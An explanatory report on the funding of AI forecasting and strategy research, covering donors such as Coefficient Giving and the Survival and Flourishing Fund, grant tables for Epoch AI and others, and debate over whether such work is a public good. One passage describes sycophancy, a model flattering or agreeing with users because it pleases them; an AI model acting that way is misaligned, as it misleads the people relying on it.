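# Funding and incentives in forecasting and strategy research on advanced AI

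## Who produces forecasts and strategy research on advanced AI, and who pays

Forecasting and strategy research on advanced AI is the study of when AI systems will be able to do most of what people can do, and of how governments, companies and others should act as that point approaches. Nonprofits produce most of the published work, donors pay for most of it, and readers usually get it free. People in the field disagree about whether a different way of paying would make the forecasts more accurate, whether conclusions favour the funders, and whether decision-makers use the results.

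A timeline forecast is an estimate, usually with probabilities, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London, worked on one such project, which asked subject experts and practised forecasters how better language models would change the risk of an epidemic. The experts expected models to cross certain ability thresholds only after 2030, but according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), models had already crossed them.

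Strategy research is analysis of how governments, companies and others should act as AI advances, including scenarios and policy options. GovAI does this work too. Its researchers, for example, worked out how an outside body could review whether an AI company keeps to its own safety commitments. Nobody can score such a proposal against events the way they can score a predicted date.

Forecasts and strategy research often appear in the same document. Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI on AI and bioterrorism contains a conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if a stated action or event comes first. Righetti supposed that AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 more expected deaths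 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments) reviewed the report and arrived at similar central estimates, all of them very uncertain. The forecast was meant to turn safety test results into a figure for risk.

Estimates of this sort come mostly from judgmental forecasting, in which people weigh the evidence and give probabilities that others can later score against what happened. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* contrasts this method with weather forecasting, which relies mainly on large sets of structured data. No such data exist for new technology or events that have never occurred.

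A funder can be a donor, which pays for work without buying it for its own use, or a client, which pays for work to use in its own decisions. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, includes both in *Funders*, its public list of larger donations and contracts. Its biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mostly gives Epoch general support. The European Union's AI Office is a client that hires Epoch for technical consultations.

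In practice, a donor can be partly a client. Coefficient also gives Epoch money for particular products, such as a public tracker of data centres. When Open Philanthropy granted $5.5 million to Metaculus, a website where people post and score forecasts, it expected better planning tools for itself and its grantees as well as for "many others".

### The producers

Epoch AI is the main example of a trend and data group. Its staff track the cost of developing AI, the energy that training uses and the obstacles to building larger systems, and they make no policy recommendations. Other forecasters project trends from figures like these.

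METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) primarily evaluates AI agents, but timeline forecasters rely heavily on its measurements. Its staff have mostly measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research, and more recently whether agents might act in ways no human intended.

The AI Futures Project writes scenarios, which are detailed stories of how events might unfold. The best known, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In *AI Futures Project*, a fundraising page on the donation website Manifund, the team says it builds scenarios from trend extrapolation, spreadsheets, conversations with experts, industry rumours and "informed guesses". The project also runs four-hour exercises in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president or the head of a leading AI company.

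The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters, and tests methods for forecasting questions that will not resolve for decades. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025), FRI's main grant pays for research on how to forecast existential risks and on early warning signals. A separate grant, listed on the website of the foundation Good Ventures, pays for a panel of AI experts who forecast AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects.

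Metaculus is a platform whose product is the combined judgment of whoever takes part. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) mentions that it also sells forecasting services, including tournaments on topics that an organisation chooses, so it has clients as well as donors.

Strategy institutes differ in size and in how far ahead they look. Forethought studies the transition to a world with AI far more capable than people, and the topics in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) include AI-assisted coups, the governance of space and possible deals between people and AI systems. GovAI stays closer to current policy. In 2025 its researchers forecast how many AI models would exceed various thresholds of training computation through 2028, so that regulators could see how many models each threshold would cover. According to Open Philanthropy, the Institute for AI Policy and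 Strategy (IAPS) works on AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power. RAND, which is far older and larger than the others, studies AI in nearly every field of policy. In *Canary*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, describes the project of that name as the institution's first attempt to assess the most advanced AI systems while they are still in development.

Governments have specialist AI bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. These bodies oversee or test AI more than they publish forecasts. The UK institute is one of METR's funders, and the European office has a small contract with METR. LawAI (2026) puts CAISI's budget at roughly $10 million a year and notes that each of the three bodies runs on less than the €190 million pay package that Meta reportedly offered one researcher.

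AI companies forecast for their own planning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, previously did scenario planning at OpenAI. Companies also contribute to published work, such as a joint report by Google DeepMind and Epoch. Investment firms appear in the public record mainly as buyers. Sequoia Capital Global Equities paid Epoch for research on how returns to one AI training method grow with scale, and a division of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates hired Epoch for consultations. Such firms have little reason to publish the forecasts they make for themselves.

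### Payers and amounts

Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn recur as funders of these organisations, and Coefficient Giving provides more money. Tallinn, an Estonian software entrepreneur, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the fund's unusual way of dividing money. Twelve evaluators each draw a curve for every application, showing how much good they expect an extra dollar to do at each level of funding. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how far to defer to each. Software uses these curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money. The evaluators revise their curves as they talk, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. The 2025 round produced recommendations totaling $34.33 million, across many causes besides forecasting.

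The table gives the main sums for each producer except Epoch, which has a separate table because its list is long. Grants listed under "Coefficient Giving" include those made under its former name. The amounts from SFF's 2025 round are recommendations, and parts of them depend on other donors also giving.

| Producer | Payer | Amount | Date and purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The Audacious Project | about $17 million | October 2024, for testing advanced AI | METR |
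| METR | SFF | $548,000 | 2025, general support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| AI Futures Project | SFF | $1.44 million | reported September 2025 | Manifund |
| AI Futures Project | private donors | $3.05 million | reported September 2025 | Manifund |
| FRI | Coefficient Giving | $10,080,000 | February 2025, two grants over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | Coefficient Giving | $1,071,000 | two years, panel of AI experts | Good Ventures |
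| Metaculus | Coefficient Giving | $11,250,000 | three grants for the platform, the last in April 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | SFF | $750,000 | 2025, general support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| GovAI | SFF | $756,000 | 2025, general support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| IAPS | Coefficient Giving | $2,916,898 | salaries and running costs | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | SFF | $572,000 | 2025, general support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
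| Forethought | SFF | $103,000 | 2025, general support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | SFF | $1,022,000 | 2025, general support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CAISI | US government | about $10 million a year | whole budget | LawAI |

METR's largest entry is its share, about $17 million, of a joint award with RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists hosted by the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for the two together. The remaining $21 million or so is for the rest of the collaboration.

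Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totaling just under $13 million. IAPS received a further $828,049 in April 2024, according to Open Philanthropy (2024).

Epoch itemises every donation of $70,000 or more.

| Donor to Epoch AI | Donations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 (October 2026); $600,000 (July 2026, computing); $2,740,000 (March 2026, data centre tracker); $8,500,000 (April 2025); $70,000 (March 2025, mathematics benchmark); $4,132,488 (April 2024); $6,922,565 (April 2023); $188,558 (February 2023); $1,960,000 (June 2022) | $47,845,707 |
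| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $451,000 (October 2026); $195,000 (May 2026) | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 (January 2025) | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 (January 2025) | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 (January 2025, new benchmark) | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | $85,000 (September 2025); $80,000 (September 2024) | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 (December 2025, robotics research) | $100,000 |
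| Carl Shulman | $100,000 (March 2023) | $100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | no amount stated (December 2025) | not counted |
| **All stated amounts** | | **$50,056,707** |

Coefficient accounts for $47,845,707 of the $50,056,707 on the list, or 95.6%. Its October 2026 grant makes up 45% of the total, but without that grant its share is still 92%. Tallinn and the fund he finances account for more than half of the rest.

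The calculation covers only donations of $70,000 or more and excludes the Schmidt Sciences gift. It also leaves out Epoch's income from contracts with governments, AI companies and investors, for which Epoch publishes no amounts. These missing items would have to exceed $45 million for Coefficient to have supplied less than half of Epoch's income over the whole period, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's statement that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Epoch also does not say how many years the October grant covers, so readers cannot work out its yearly income from the list.

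The AI Futures Project also depends on few sources, but different ones. It names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor" as its main sources, and also receives smaller gifts. In September 2025 it reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million, about two thirds of the total, from private donors who are not publicly named. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $3.05 million came from the major individual donor.

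The fund's announcement lists $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which probably includes the $1.44 million published separately. The larger sum includes a $500,000 pledge to match other people's gifts and a $95,000 advance made before the round ended, and subtracting these leaves exactly $1.44 million. Adding the two published figures would therefore probably count most of the grant twice.

METR's income is more spread out. Besides the Audacious Project, it names seven foundations, two pooled funds, the UK AI Security Institute and several individuals as donors. Coefficient is not named, though the list ends with "many others". METR accepts no payment from AI companies.

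GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly double what it spent in 2024. It wrote in an undated policy statement that Open Philanthropy had supplied most of its funding up to then. Its 2025 report lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, as funders but does not give the amounts. GovAI and IAPS both have policies against accepting donations from for-profit organisations.

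Forethought planned to spend between $4.1 million and $5.1 million in 2026, enough for 13 to 16 full-time staff. Coefficient and Longview both evaluated it and now recommend it to donors in their networks. Such recommendations can direct money to a group without any payment appearing under the grantmaker's name.

### How the pattern arose

In July 2015, AI Impacts, an early project on when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow, had $58,010 in new funding. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The total was enough to pay one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The Future of Life Institute's money came from a contest that distributed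 about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, which is now the field's dominant grantmaker.

Open Philanthropy began making its own forecasting grants in the same year. Its *Forecasting* page says they supported the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for work on selecting and training good forecasters, and later FRI and Metaculus. Some early money for AI questions came through contracts for tournaments. Metaculus had a $100,000 contract for one on the future of machine learning. Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind, another forecasting company, $121,124 to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI hardware, test performance, research trends and economic impact. These contracts were purchases of forecasts on set topics, unlike the general support that came later.

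Budgets stayed small for years. By July 2022, AI Impacts had received a little over $950,000 from four donors, nearly half of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, going by the totals in the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. AI Impacts later said it was not fully funded through 2023.

Funding grew from 2022 on. Epoch received its first grant from Open Philanthropy in June of that year and FRI had support by December, while Metaculus moved from tournament contracts to grants of several million dollars for its platform. Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate programme in 2024, and by late 2025 it counted 31 grants worth more than $44 million. Some of the newer grants funded forecasting by language models. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments between language models and people, and gave the company Mantic $610,000 to improve language-model forecasts and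 apply them to AI governance.

The separate forecasting fund has since closed, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. The grant Epoch received in October 2026 was about half of everything the forecasting programme had given by late 2025, and nearly 400 times the amount AI Impacts announced in 2015.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, again with Tallinn as funder. EA Funds, which pools money from many donors, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with one for AI that will also support forecasting. Its managers expect far more money from donors soon, but think too few organisations are ready to use it.

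### Gaps in the public record

No one can calculate total spending on forecasting from these figures, because most of the large grants are general support, which the recipients also spend on many other things. GovAI's $11.9 million paid for research, three-month fellowships for more than 80 people, and fitting out a new London office. Epoch also builds benchmarks, METR spends most of its effort on tests, and none of the three publishes the cost of its forecasts separately.

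Published grant totals can also include conditional pledges. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was pledged to match gifts from other donors. These matching pledges made up $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000 and $428,000 of METR's $548,000. The announcement came too early to show whether the matching gifts arrived.

Money from clients is even harder to trace. Epoch names its larger clients but gives no prices, and it may omit engagements under $30,000. Most forecasts that AI companies, investment firms and governments make for themselves leave no public record. The statement that donors pay for most of this work therefore applies only to published work. An investment firm with large stakes in AI could be spending more on private forecasts than Epoch spends on public ones without outsiders knowing.

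A list of grants doesn't show whether money changed what researchers concluded. Donors publish the grants they make but seldom the applications they reject. A donor may fund a group because they already agree, or the group may come to agree with the donor after receiving the money, and the database entry would look the same in both cases.

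## The view that donors must pay because no single user will

The main argument for donor funding is that published forecasts are public goods, which markets undersupply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines these as goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the producer cannot keep from people who have not paid. Street lighting and scientific ideas are common examples. A forecast of AI progress fits the definition once it is published, because any number of ministries, companies and charities can read it without using it up, and none of them has to pay.

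Suppose a forecast costs $1 million to produce and is worth $20,000 to each of 200 organisations, because each will make slightly better decisions with it. The forecast is worth $4 million in total, so somebody should produce it. But an organisation that paid for it alone would lose $980,000.

The 200 organisations could split the bill at $5,000 each, which would leave each of them $15,000 better off. But if only those who agree to pay share the cost and everyone can read the result, each organisation does better by refusing, whatever the others do. If the other 199 pay, the last one can keep its $5,000 and still read the forecast, which leaves it $20,000 better off. If nobody else pays, it would face the whole $1 million bill. If all of them refuse, they forgo a net benefit of $3 million.

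A forecast is worth producing when v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c, where each v is its value to one user and c is its cost. A lone buyer will pay only if its own v is greater than c. Many forecasts could meet the first condition and fail the second, and donors are supposed to pay for these. A donor who cares about all 200 organisations, or about the people their decisions affect, can count the whole $4 million as the return on $1 million.

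Economists call this the free-rider problem. In its worst form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, nobody produces the good. In a milder form, some people pay and the rest benefit without paying, which is roughly how published AI forecasting works now.

Grantmakers have used this argument. When *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, readers on the EA Forum asked why such a useful service needed charity. Tereick replied that there "might simply be a free-riding problem" in working out how to make judgmental forecasting succeed. Forecasting from large data sets is already a big business in finance, marketing and sport. But whoever works out how to do the same with human judgment bears the full cost, and competitors can then copy the method.

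Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Economists trace this observation to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1959). Forecasters in some fields get around the problem with a track record. A retailer cannot inspect next month's sales forecast before buying it, but can check how accurate the last fifty were. Someone forecasting the effects of AI in the late 2030s has no comparable record to show.

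### Why AI forecasts are especially hard to sell

Many important questions about AI concern events years away, and prediction markets reward long-range forecasts poorly. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if AI has reached some milestone by then, and a trader buys it for 50 cents, correctly believing that the chance is 60%. The expected profit is 20%, but the money is tied up for 14 years, so the return is about 1.3% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, argues for ending most forecasting grants but accepts that locked-up capital is a problem for long-range markets on useful questions.

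FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, replied to Abramovitch in *Comment on Forecasting Is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* (2026), adding that markets give weak incentives on unlikely events and discourage traders from explaining their reasoning. Markets also lack a good way to collect forecasts of a policy's effects, which in FRI's experience are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. Rosenberg also argues that the usual forecasting platforms do not attract the experts whom officials rely on, so government reports cannot easily cite the results. Rosenberg proposes paying suitable experts and forecasters directly, which requires someone to fund them.

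Some organisations would pay well for an AI forecast if they could keep it to themselves. An investment firm that learns early how much electricity AI will need can buy shares in power producers before the price rises, and publication would end that advantage. So the customers with the most to spend often have the best reason to keep the results private. The result, as Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla describes it in *What is Epoch?* (2025), is that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get "a limited and delayed view".

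A commenter on Abramovitch's post mentioned decision-makers who would use forecasts in their work but have no mandate to support forecasting and face restrictions on spending money on it. Even a price of $5,000 could be too high for them, whatever the forecast was worth.

The people with the most at stake may not be able to commission research. A worker whose job AI might replace in 2035 is unlikely to order a study, and people not yet born cannot pay for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a similar problem with climate change: older and richer people alive today might not gain from restraint even if they all cooperated, because each generation passes the harm from its resource use to the next. If AI poses risks of the same kind, the 200 organisations would fund too few forecasts even under a perfect agreement, because they would consider only the benefits to themselves.

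### Rosenberg's comparison with public data and think tanks

Rosenberg thinks FRI is most similar to organisations that measure things for everyone's use, such as Epoch and Our World in Data, which publishes free statistics on global trends. Rosenberg also compares it to policy think tanks, including GovAI, IAPS and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their benefits are hard to count because they are spread thinly over many readers. Rosenberg gives examples of influence on particular decisions, but many of the details are confidential.

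The comparison describes the product reasonably well. Sevilla also names Our World in Data as an organisation that does similar work to Epoch, while calling it not quite the right analogue. The comparison is weaker as a defence of the spending, because Rosenberg is also disappointed by most attempts to evaluate think tanks and public-good research. If nobody has measured the benefits of those organisations well, a donor cannot learn from the comparison whether FRI's benefits are large. Rosenberg would like to see more thorough comparisons, and agrees that funders should respond to the results.

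Rosenberg also argues that donors and governments are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, and that if forecasts are changing people's views about it, "a very small fraction" of the money could reasonably go to getting a clearer picture. If a funder moves 1% of an AI policy budget into measurement, the other 99% has to become only about 1% more effective to make up for the loss. On a budget of $1 billion, 1% is $10 million, close to the total of FRI's two main grants for three years.

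Even a 1% gain requires somebody to spend money differently, and better, because of a forecast. If the funder would have backed the same projects anyway, the $10 million has produced no gain.

Tereick defended the earlier programme in similar terms in 2024, when forecasting had received about 1% of Open Philanthropy's total spending. Tereick wrote that the field did not have to become a multibillion-dollar industry to justify that much. Such percentages depend on what counts as forecasting. In the same discussion, the forecaster Eli Lifland excluded Epoch's grants, classing them as AI work.

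Rosenberg runs an organisation that depends on these grants, and discloses this at the start of the reply. Rosenberg also acknowledges that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, and is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact in future.

### What Coefficient Giving said its grants were for

The largest donor to forecasting gave reasons that mixed public benefit with its own needs. In the 2024 announcement, Tereick wrote that the programme's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. It would support projects that encouraged decision-makers to use forecasting or supplied accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly affect their choices. It would also continue its general support for forecasting research and the forecasting community, as prerequisites for the rest. Tereick was unsure which type of project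 was most promising.

When a commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy mostly needed forecasts for its own grantmaking, Tereick confirmed that this had partly motivated past grants and would probably be an important motivation in future. To that extent, Open Philanthropy was paying for forecasts for its own use, and free riding does not explain the grants. A funder that moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year might well find a $1 million forecast worth buying for itself, and publishing the result would then cost it almost nothing.

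The fund's later page gave a more general reason. Officials in fields such as national security and public health often rely on intuition or vague language, so nobody can tell whether "probably" means 60% or 90%, or check afterwards whose judgment was good. Coefficient Giving wanted them to use explicit probabilities, especially where mistakes about AI or biotechnology could be disastrous. It paid for platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments on subjects relevant to its other programmes, and efforts to get forecasts used in important decisions.

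The fund's request for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February 2026. Coefficient Giving planned to award $8 million to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. One half of the request was for AI systems that produce forecasts or help with parts of forecasting, such as breaking a vague question into measurable ones. Coefficient wanted forecasts that did well under a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. It also wanted forecasts that could guide action. An estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax could help someone choose a policy, whereas most people wouldn't know what to do on learning that a candidate's chance of winning had risen from 45% to 60%.

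The half on sound reasoning rested on a market failure other than free riding, namely that users may prefer the worse product. Coefficient expected AI companies to deal with glaring errors, such as invented court cases, without help from donors, but it was less confident about subtle errors and biases that would not hurt sales. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them, may even help sales, because mild flattery often leaves people more satisfied. The donor therefore pays for research that customers have not asked for.

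Coefficient also considered the risk that better forecasting tools would speed up AI development in general. It judged that the work was more likely to do good on balance, partly because the sums were modest.

Coefficient announced the fund's closure on 25 February 2026, 19 days after the deadline, and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. One commenter on Abramovitch's post counted $15.9 million in grants from the fund in 2025. The economics of public goods had not changed in those 19 days, so it cannot have determined the size of the budget.

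### What the argument leaves open

The argument supports only the conclusion that separate private buyers will pay for fewer published forecasts than users as a group would want. It does not follow that nobody will pay. Economists have tested the problem by letting people put money into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. People typically contribute 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they contribute less as the game is repeated. Users also differ in size. If one AI company among the 200 stood to gain $1.2 million from the forecast, it would buy the forecast alone and probably keep it private.

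More important, the worked example's value of $20,000 per organisation is an assumption. If the forecast were worth only $4,000 to each organisation, its total value would be $800,000 and nobody should produce it. An outsider would see much the same thing in both cases: 200 organisations that read free forecasts and do not pay for them. Tereick was right that the lack of a large industry does not prove judgmental forecasting useless, but nor does it prove that forecasting is an underfunded public good.

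Users' answers about what they would pay are unreliable. They have a reason to give a low figure if they expect to be billed based on it, and they can give a high one at no cost to themselves if they expect a donor to pay.

Private incentives also encourage too much forecasting. Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that early information lets its owner profit at the expense of people who don't yet have it, even if the information is of no use to society as a whole. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes Hirshleifer's thought experiment about a community of identical people who could pay an outsider to tell all of them, at the same moment, which future will occur. They should pay nothing, because nobody would gain an edge over anyone else and, in Hirshleifer's model, nobody can use the news to increase what there is to share.

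AI forecasts are an exception to that result only when someone can act on them, for example by writing a safety rule earlier or stocking up on vaccines. Their public value therefore depends on whether someone uses them in a real decision. Hirshleifer's point also bears on which topics donors choose. Investors may already spend plenty on predicting which chipmaker will do well. A donor's money probably adds more when spent on a question such as how far a given safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, because the answer could be useful and few people could trade on it.

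Even people who accept that some forecasts are public goods disagree about what donors should fund. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting projects to organisations, commented under Abramovitch's post that core platforms such as Metaculus deserved some support as a public good, in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, but that donors had given far too much to platforms and research. An employee of the charity adviser Founders Pledge distinguished work on new techniques from efforts to popularise forecasting, build it into institutions or supply forecasts that many people use. The employee saw little point in making forecasts more precise, because they knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%.

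Ozzie Gooen, who works in the field, suggested much higher spending in the discussion of Tereick's announcement. He said the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, might put 5% to 30% of its resources into evaluation, forecasting and similar research for its own use. The public-good argument is compatible with both this range and the Swift Centre's figure.

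Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which could change the example. At a hundredth of the price, the $1 million forecast would cost $10,000, half its value to a single organisation, so each of the 200 would be willing to buy its own. They might spend $2 million in total on nearly identical forecasts, which would be wasteful, but every organisation would have one and a donor would have less reason to pay. The case for donors would remain stronger for things that each organisation would rather leave others to pay for, such as public tests of which AI forecasters are accurate.

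Free forecasts may also make a paid market less likely to develop. In research on US public radio cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each dollar of government money reduced private contributions by only 12 to 19 cents. The effect may be larger for forecasts, however, because those contributions were gifts, and a company may see little reason to buy a forecast if Metaculus offers a similar one for free.

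### Other ways to pay for public forecasts

Government funding deals with free riding directly, because taxpayers cannot opt out. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that the state should build lighthouses, since nobody could make ships pay for the light they used. A government could pay the $1 million for a forecast and publish it, including for people who could never have commissioned it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has already done this on a small scale by commissioning work on computing trends from Epoch AI, which gave the agency a private report and published the data. Officials would still have to guess how much a forecast was worth to everyone else, and they might avoid questions with embarrassing answers.

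With a consortium of subscribers, the users would make that judgment themselves. Fifty organisations paying the full $20,000, or 200 paying $5,000, would cover the cost, and their willingness to join would be evidence that the forecast had some value. The organisers could agree to collect the pledges only if enough came in. If the project needed all 200, a single refusal would stop it, so an organisation that refused would lose $20,000 of value to save $5,000. In experiments, higher thresholds of this kind increase contributions but make the group less likely to reach the target.

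The consortium could instead restrict the forecast to members, which gives every user a reason to pay. But if 100 organisations joined at $10,000 each, the other 100 would miss out on benefits worth $2 million, even though letting them read the forecast would cost nothing. Releasing the forecast publicly after a delay would recover some of those benefits. Consortia should work best among a few participants who know one another. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot, because each will try to leave the burden to the rest. A consortium should therefore work better among the handful of companies building the most advanced AI than among the world's ministries and charities.

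A funder can offer a prize for the best forecast on a question without knowing in advance which forecasters are good. But someone still has to provide the money, and a prize for a forecast about 2040 could not reward accuracy until 2040. In a comment on Tereick's announcement, Lifland wrote that a Metaculus tournament on AI questions had attracted few forecasters despite a large prize pool, and guessed that it had significantly improved almost no important decisions. Lifland thought later tournaments might do better because advances in AI were giving people more interesting things to predict.

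A donor could also promise to pay after a forecast had proved useful. That would avoid Arrow's difficulty, because the payer would see the forecast and its effects before deciding what it was worth. Forecasters would have a strong reason to find out what decision-makers needed. But they would have to cover their costs for months or years, which favours groups that already have money. Proof of usefulness would often be hard to get, because much of FRI's work with companies and governments is confidential. A persuasive forecast can also change a decision and still turn out wrong, so the payer would need to check accuracy as well as influence.

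Some producers already sell private work to help pay for public work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar arrangement for British lighthouses, in which nobody could charge a ship at sea for the light, but ports could collect dues when it docked. Epoch AI aims to charge its clients at least as much as industry consultants do, and spends the profits mainly on public data and independent reports. A consultancy with no public database to maintain could undercut it. Client work also takes up staff time, and the clients choose the questions.

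## The view that work without clients is not tested and donors should cut it

Donors who accept the public-good argument don't expect forecasts to have buyers, so they can keep funding forecasts that nobody buys. Marcus Abramovitch argues in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that forecasting has had enough money and time to prove itself and has failed. He held first place for about a year on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and made a mid-five-figure sum on real-money markets. He points out that he would gain status if people came to see forecasting as useful.

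Abramovitch argues that people should start with a problem and then look for a tool that solves it, but that supporters of forecasting start with the tool, much as cryptocurrency enthusiasts look for uses for a blockchain. By his estimate, donors connected with effective altruism have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, enough that outsiders should be able to see gains. Most of the money paid for platforms and software, and little of it for answers to important questions. He thinks donors keep funding forecasting because effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community interested in clear reasoning) enjoy it and have made it part of their culture.

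### Which kinds of work the argument covers

Abramovitch uses "forecasting" mainly to mean prediction markets and judgmental forecasting of the kind Philip Tetlock popularized. Many people each spend a little time on a precise question, and someone combines their probabilities. When Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*, asked about the scope, Abramovitch replied that he also meant other kinds of forecasting, including that scenario.

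Abramovitch objects to *AI 2027* for a different reason. He expects its predictions to fail even if they get twice as long to come true, and he fears that people who warn about AI will then lose credibility. In the scenario, for example, a robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Abramovitch would bet that robots will have taken over less than 20% of the oceans by the end of 2032. Lifland agreed that this was more likely than not, but put the chance of robots taking over at least that much at about one in three. He shared some of the worry about lost credibility but was unsure how large the effect would be.

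Abramovitch thinks scenarios will prove wrong, but he objects to forecasting platforms because he thinks nobody uses their results. A donor persuaded by the case against Metaculus would therefore need a separate reason to stop funding scenarios.

Lifland partly agreed about aggregated probabilities, whose record so far he called "not great". He is more excited about long, careful work that gives people new ways to think about a problem, and he changed his job for that reason. But he expects crowd forecasts to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because forecasters will have better trends to extend and the questions will need fewer steps of abstract reasoning. Donors fund both scenarios and platforms, so Lifland's preference must be based on the content of the work rather than on which of them has clients.

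### Whether forecasting is a tool in search of a problem

An essay prize on Manifund was about how to "leverage forecasting into better decisions", which Abramovitch considers the wrong question. The executive director of the Swift Centre submitted *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. In its last call for forecasting proposals, the donor Coefficient Giving counted evidence of demand from decision-makers in an applicant's favour but did not require it.

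Some readers disagreed that there was no problem to solve. One had posted questions on Metaculus because they wanted the answers, but usually learned little because so few people responded. That reader thought there were plenty of important questions, but that the field was bad at turning money into good forecasts on them. Another argued that every decision rests on beliefs about what will happen, so anyone who wants better decisions already has a use for better beliefs. A third thought that having a tool half-developed before the problem arrives could save years, and mentioned blockchain, which companies are starting to use to trace critical minerals.

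The philosophical reply is correct but would justify almost any research. A better forecast would change nothing for a minister who already has a good idea of the probabilities but lacks the time, votes or money to act on them. Abramovitch's point is a sound warning about how to pick projects, but it does not show that forecasting has no uses, because people sometimes build a tool before they find a good use for it.

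### How much donors spent and what they should have to show for it

The total of nearly $100 million is hard to confirm. Open Philanthropy counted a little over $44 million in its own forecasting grants by late 2025, so other donors, or grants filed under other headings, would have to make up the rest. Some of Abramovitch's individual figures are imprecise. He wrote that Sage, which makes forecasting software, had received millions, but Open Philanthropy's *Sage Software Tools for Forecasting* records a grant of $550,000, though Sage may have received other grants.

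The Swift Centre's director objected that the centre had not received millions and that most of its earnings came from projects for organisations that wanted help with decisions. Abramovitch replied that he had added up figures from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and would correct the post. But according to EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, the centre had received $2 million by July 2022 from the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Neither account explains the difference, but FTX went bankrupt four months later, so perhaps the centre never got all the money or had to return some.

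Abramovitch wants results as visible as those of other charities, and cites the hundreds of millions of hens no longer in cages and the roughly 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. One commenter thought this was the wrong comparison, because most forecasting money comes from donors focused on AI and the long-term future and would not have gone to hens or malaria nets. The commenter guessed that perhaps $10 million a year of such money went to forecasting, and had to include METR and *AI 2027* to reach that figure.

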